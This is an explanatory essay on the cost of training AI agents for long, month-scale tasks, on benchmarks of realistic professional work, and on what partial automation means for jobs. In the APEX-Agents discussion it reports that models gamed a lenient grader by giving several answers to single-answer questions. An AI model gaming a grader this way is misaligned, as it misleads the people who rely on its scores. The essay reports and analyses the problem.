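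The lab could instead run the first three weeks once, save the result and try 64 different versions of the last week. This takes about a quarter of the tokens of 64 full attempts. But all the attempts then share their first three weeks, so the model can't learn anything about how to handle those weeks by comparing the attempts.

Labs can also start with short attempts and lengthen them as the model improves. One schedule tested in *Elastic Horizon* (2026) starts with a limit of 15 interactions per attempt and raises it in stages to 50. The paper's own method, which adjusts the limit during training, adds less than 0.1% to the computing. Training a model with 7 billion weights for 200 updates takes about 320 hours of chip time. Researchers can therefore test such ideas without much computing, though 50 interactions is still far less than a month of work.

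Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Marathoner*, trained a model on much longer tasks. They made 100,000 programming tasks from changes that people had contributed to open-source projects, half of them with more than 1,000 lines of new code. They made harder assignments by joining five random tasks into one. The model first imitated successful attempts by Kimi K3, a stronger model, then trained with RL, with extra reward for useful actions late in an attempt. On very hard tasks, it can work for more than ten hours and issue more than 1,000 commands. But the joined tasks test endurance more than planning, because they are unrelated and the model's decisions in the first don't affect the fifth.

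Teams of agents can also shorten the wait. If ten agents can share 80% of a month-long task and one agent must do the rest, the time falls to 28% (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10), or from 13 days to less than four. The team doesn't use fewer tokens, and usually uses more, because the agents have to read one another's work. The founders warn that using several agents could increase the cost per task. A single grade for the whole team also makes it hard to tell which agent caused a failure.

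Labs may not need many month-long tasks. Greenblatt has already seen models complete software projects that would take experts months. If habits learned in tasks of a few hours carry over to longer ones, labs would avoid most of the cost in the table. Such carryover is more plausible for software than for an account administrator's dealings with customers over several weeks.

AI can also build the environments. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that filtered 450,000 proposed code changes down to 21,336 usable tasks, using a language model to work out how to install each project. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. The founders expected leading labs to move away from cheaply generated tasks, but these tasks remain important, at least for other developers.

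AI can also make existing environments harder. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) adds dependencies and prerequisite work to tasks. On one set of tasks, these changes reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.7% to 28.6%. Three models improved after training on recorded attempts at such tasks, though this training used imitation rather than RL.

Cheaper construction saves a limited amount because computing is the larger expense. If a typical task costs $630 to build and $2,400 in computing, building it for nothing reduces the total by only about a fifth. For a month-long task, the computing for a single run would cost several times even the rare $20,000 building price, unless the model needed far fewer tokens. Generated tasks also contain more faults. An impossible task wastes one run, which costs $480 at the founders' prices, before the lab can drop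 it. A grader that accepts bad work does more harm, because the model learns from every attempt the grader wrongly passes.

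## From completed tasks to whole jobs

Even if a lab can afford the training, a model that does separate tasks well may still be unable to do a whole job. During 2026 the best models caught up with professionals on many self-contained office assignments, but they completed only about one in six freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. AI has also greatly increased how much software code people produce, but it has had a much smaller effect on the number of products they release.

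### Four tests of realistic work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one task, described in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote for a possible client. Other experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

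In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, music and games. The average project took 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI model attempts the same project, and three evaluators compare its version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

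*TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a small software firm where the model browses internal websites, writes code and messages colleagues. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later test that builds on this one, language models play the colleagues and a script gives partial credit at checkpoints. Because a script has to check the results, most tasks have a clear goal, and the model never has to propose a new product.

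For *APEX-Agents* (2026), investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 fictional projects, each with its own files and applications. The tasks take an expert about two hours each, and roughly 90% require a written answer. A language model grades the answer against a rubric. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which reuses the tasks, counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion.

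The table compares the first results with newer ones. The newer scores for GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Both scores for TheAgentCompany come from versions of the original paper.

| Test | First best score | Newer best score | What it leaves out of the job |
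|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | Finding out what needs doing, unwritten know-how, dealing with people |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | Talking to the client, teamwork, work whose results take time to appear |
| TheAgentCompany | 24% (December 2024) | 30% (2025) | Most other occupations, open-ended creative work, real colleagues |
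| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (January 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | Questions and feedback from clients, the firm's wider business |

TheAgentCompany's scores are too old to show what current models can do. The two APEX-Agents scores come from different sets of tasks. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with one right answer, because the grader checked only whether that answer appeared. They selected and clarified 240 tasks and gave no credit for hedged answers. In September Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the new set. The November score is comparable only if it also measures the share of tasks passed outright. Mercor also publishes the average share of criteria met, which is always at least as high as the share of tasks passed.

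Bennett and colleagues also ran each task four times. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, but it passed only 56.3% of the tasks on all four runs.

Comparisons between models and people on GDPval have become rarer. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gave ratings from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose judges compare models with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer its work to that of the 1,600-point reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about 82% of the time. The ratings don't show how often judges would prefer its work to a professional's.

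Mercor has written new tasks in the style of GDPval and grades them itself. Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks and 75.8% on the new ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or the new tasks may be harder.

### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from what the model has to produce. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly require text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index requires visual or audio work. In that index's first round, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the models' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In a 2026 example, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude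 3D model that didn't match it.

Scores can also fall sharply within one profession when the model has to deliver a finished product. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% on the legal tasks in APEX-Agents. The legal software company Harvey has a test that grades finished memos and marked-up contracts, and the best model in Mercor's November results scored 27.4% on it.

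Programming shows the same pattern. Opus 5.5 scored 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs a fault in an existing program. It scored 54.6% on FrontierCode, which grades whether a project would accept a model's change. On ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a whole program from the documentation and a working copy, it scored 20.0%. ProgramBench resembles the replication training that Mechanize's founders proposed.

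A second reason is how much the model has to find out for itself. GDPval tasks come with all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse without some of it. In the revised APEX-Agents, the model may have to look through old emails to learn which accounting convention a client prefers. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, although they did much better in those runs.

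Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* uses this point to explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since the Index uses the kind of briefs that clients write. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project, so missing information probably isn't the main cause of the low scores.

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. So METR's time horizons can't predict which of these projects a model will complete.

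The software and budget around the model matter too. In the first tests, models had one hour and few of the necessary programs. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from these changes, but the published results don't separate them from improvements in the models. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the July score as 16.1%.)

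Finally, scores depend on who grades the work. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about as often. Experts grading GDPval agreed 71% of the time.

Automated judges can accept far more work than people would. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files in real applications, and tuned it on older models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. If a lab used this judge as a grader in training, at least 65% of the rewards would go to work that a client would reject. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but training also requires ranking attempts at the same project.

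### When automating 90% of the tasks leaves a person in place

Suppose the laboratory equipment supplier employs ten account administrators who each work 40 hours a week. An AI system takes over 90% of their tasks, and people still have to assign and check its work. The human hours that remain are:

hours left = original hours × (1 − f + f × c)

Here f is the share of the original hours that the AI takes over, and c is the time people spend assigning and checking tasks, as a fraction of the time those tasks used to take. The result depends on how long the remaining tasks are and how much checking the AI needs.

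| Assumptions | Hours left per former job | Administrators needed in a firm with ten |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining 10% of tasks take 10% of the hours; checking takes a tenth of the old time | 7.6 | 2 |
| The remaining 10% of tasks take 40% of the hours; checking takes a tenth of the old time | 18.4 | 5 |
| The remaining 10% of tasks take 10% of the hours; checking takes half of the old time | 22 | 6 |

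If Rosa were the firm's only administrator, it would still need her in all three cases, because nobody else can calm an angry customer or decide whether Hallam Instruments should get another month to pay. The firm might cut her hours or give her other duties. In the firm with ten administrators, one person can take over the remaining work of several others, so four to eight people could lose their jobs even though AI has not fully automated any of the ten jobs.

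Lower costs can also increase demand. Suppose labour is the only cost, the firm passes on all its savings, and each 1% cut in price raises the amount customers buy by about ε%. Then:

new employment ÷ old employment = r^(1 − ε)

where r is the human time needed for each unit of work compared with before. In the first row of the table, r is 0.19. If demand doesn't respond to price (ε = 0), the ten jobs become about two. At ε = 0.5 they become about four, at ε = 1 there are still ten, and above that employment grows. A supplier won't gain many customers by handling invoices more cheaply, so its administrators are probably near the bottom of this range. Demand for software may respond more strongly.

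People who lose their tasks to a machine have usually moved to tasks that the machine can't do. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of human calculators, who moved to work that electronic calculators couldn't do. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work without overfitting would probably have general enough skills to learn the new tasks too. If so, past automation is a poor guide to how many jobs will replace the lost ones.

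Automating 100% of a job is also very different from automating 90% of it. If a person must still do a tenth of the work, output per person can rise at most tenfold, however fast the AI becomes. That limit disappears once AI can do the last tenth, which is one reason a drop-in remote worker would be worth so much more to an employer than a very good assistant.

An AI that usually fails can still save money if it is cheap to try. A client who tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer when it fails would avoid paying a freelancer for 15.8% of projects, which saves about $100 per project when averaged over all projects. The client comes out ahead only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than that. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing on each project, so trying it on everything might lose money. The savings could also be smaller, because models may succeed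 mainly on inexpensive projects. In the first round, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value of all projects.

### More code, fewer finished products

Software companies adopted AI early, so they offer some of the best evidence of what happens when it speeds up one part of a job. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at three companies. Developers who had an AI assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

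Later tools had larger effects on code writing. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The total gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

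The effects shrank with each step towards a finished product. MIT Sloan reports that the same developers worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links. AI speeds up code writing, but people still have to decide what to build, test it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula for such cases, with equal weight on each part for the sake of the example:

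output = [½ × (code writing)^(−3) + ½ × (human effort on the rest)^(−3)]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, and every quantity starts at 1. If code writing rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%. The actual increase in releases was close to this. However, other weights would give different results, and the estimate describes tools that needed people for the remaining steps, so it doesn't predict what would happen if AI could do those steps too.

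*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows one of these weak links. It follows 802 developers at a company that ordered them to double their output with AI. Each developer's pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read.

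The company let more changes skip human review, and the reviewers didn't get faster. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also approved roughly twice as many changes without leaving a comment.

An employer can therefore ease a bottleneck by accepting less human oversight, without waiting for a better model. The share of code changes that were reversed stayed steady, which suggests that the reduced oversight did no obvious harm. But a company may keep untidy code for years without reversing it, and developers told to double their output have a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

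### Employment and jobs handed over entirely

The clearest signs of lost employment are among people at the start of their careers. In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The comparison controls for changes that affected a whole firm, so a general slump in technology hiring is a less likely explanation. It does not show that AI had taken over any job completely, since a firm that needs eight administrators instead of ten can cut back by not hiring beginners.

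Whole jobs have survived despite the wide adoption of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that nearly 53% of people used generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, and that it spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. The report also finds that employers in many sectors increasingly want people with AI skills.

Customer service is the job that has come closest to being handed over to AI. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for this work again. The AI continued to handle routine requests, so it had taken over much of the work but could not replace everyone who did it.

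OpenAI describes similar divisions of labour among its own staff. Its finance team used an agent to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. Its communications team built an agent that handles low-risk speaking requests and passes the others to a person. OpenAI presents these as tasks its employees delegate, and those employees remain responsible for the rest of their jobs.

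### Ability, trust and permission

A firm may keep a person in a job because the AI can't do the work, because nobody knows whether the AI will do it correctly this time, or because the law or the firm's own rules require a person. Only the first reason is about the AI's ability. Most failures on the Remote Labor Index are failures of ability, since the client could have accepted the work had it been good enough.

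Trust depends on what a mistake costs. It pays to stop checking when:

error rate × cost of an error < cost of a check

Suppose a check takes Rosa five minutes and costs the supplier $3.33. If a wrong address on an invoice costs $200 to fix, the firm can stop checking addresses once the AI gets fewer than 1.7% of them wrong. If sending confidential prices to the wrong Hallam would cost $50,000, the firm can stop checking emails only once the AI makes that mistake in fewer than one in 15,000. The same AI could therefore be ready to work alone on one duty and need constant supervision on another.

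It also takes a long time to show that an AI is this reliable. The AI would have to handle about 45,000 emails without a mistake before the supplier could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in 15,000. A simulated workplace could produce that many emails in days. Simulation is therefore also useful for testing an AI before an employer relies on it, though the less the simulation resembles the real firm, the less reliable the result.

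Better training can't remove a limit set by a licensing law or a customer's contract. But a firm can change its own rules quickly, as the software company did when it cut back human review.

Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with perfect scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents would change jobs more than remove them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Their prediction rests partly on the limits of what these tests measure, because the tests give the model a fully specified assignment, while a worker has to find out what the assignment is. Developers could build training environments that teach this skill, and some of the newer simulated companies already include it. The time people spend checking will fall only as fast as employers come to trust the results.

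### Physical work

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people can do only 37% of American jobs entirely from home. These jobs account for 46% of all wages. Many office jobs also include some physical work. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, so up to 40% of its tasks could involve work such as lifting, visiting and inspecting.

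Office simulations contain no weight, friction or touch. Developers have to simulate these separately. If the simulation is slightly wrong, a grip that holds a simulated cup may crush or drop a real one. Practice on real robots avoids this problem, but it is slow, wears out the machines and can hurt people.

The usual remedy, which resembles Mechanize's plan for offices, is to vary the simulation's friction, weights and lighting at random until the range of variations includes real-world conditions. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to turn a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand completed the turns for a moderately scrambled cube 60% of the time and for the hardest scrambles 20%. Researchers have since used similar methods to train four-legged robots to walk over mud, snow and rubble.

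These robots learned one skill each. In 2026 testers began to examine whether general language models can control robots across many tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) previewed a test with real robot arms in October and another in November with a simulated humanoid doing ten household and industrial tasks. In the second test, the model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This measures how well a model adapts to a new place, as a plumber does on every visit, but it still covers only single tasks in a simulation.

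A lab can copy a trained office model onto thousands of computers in a day. To replace a warehouse worker or a plumber, an employer also needs a robot, which somebody has to build, power, repair and insure.
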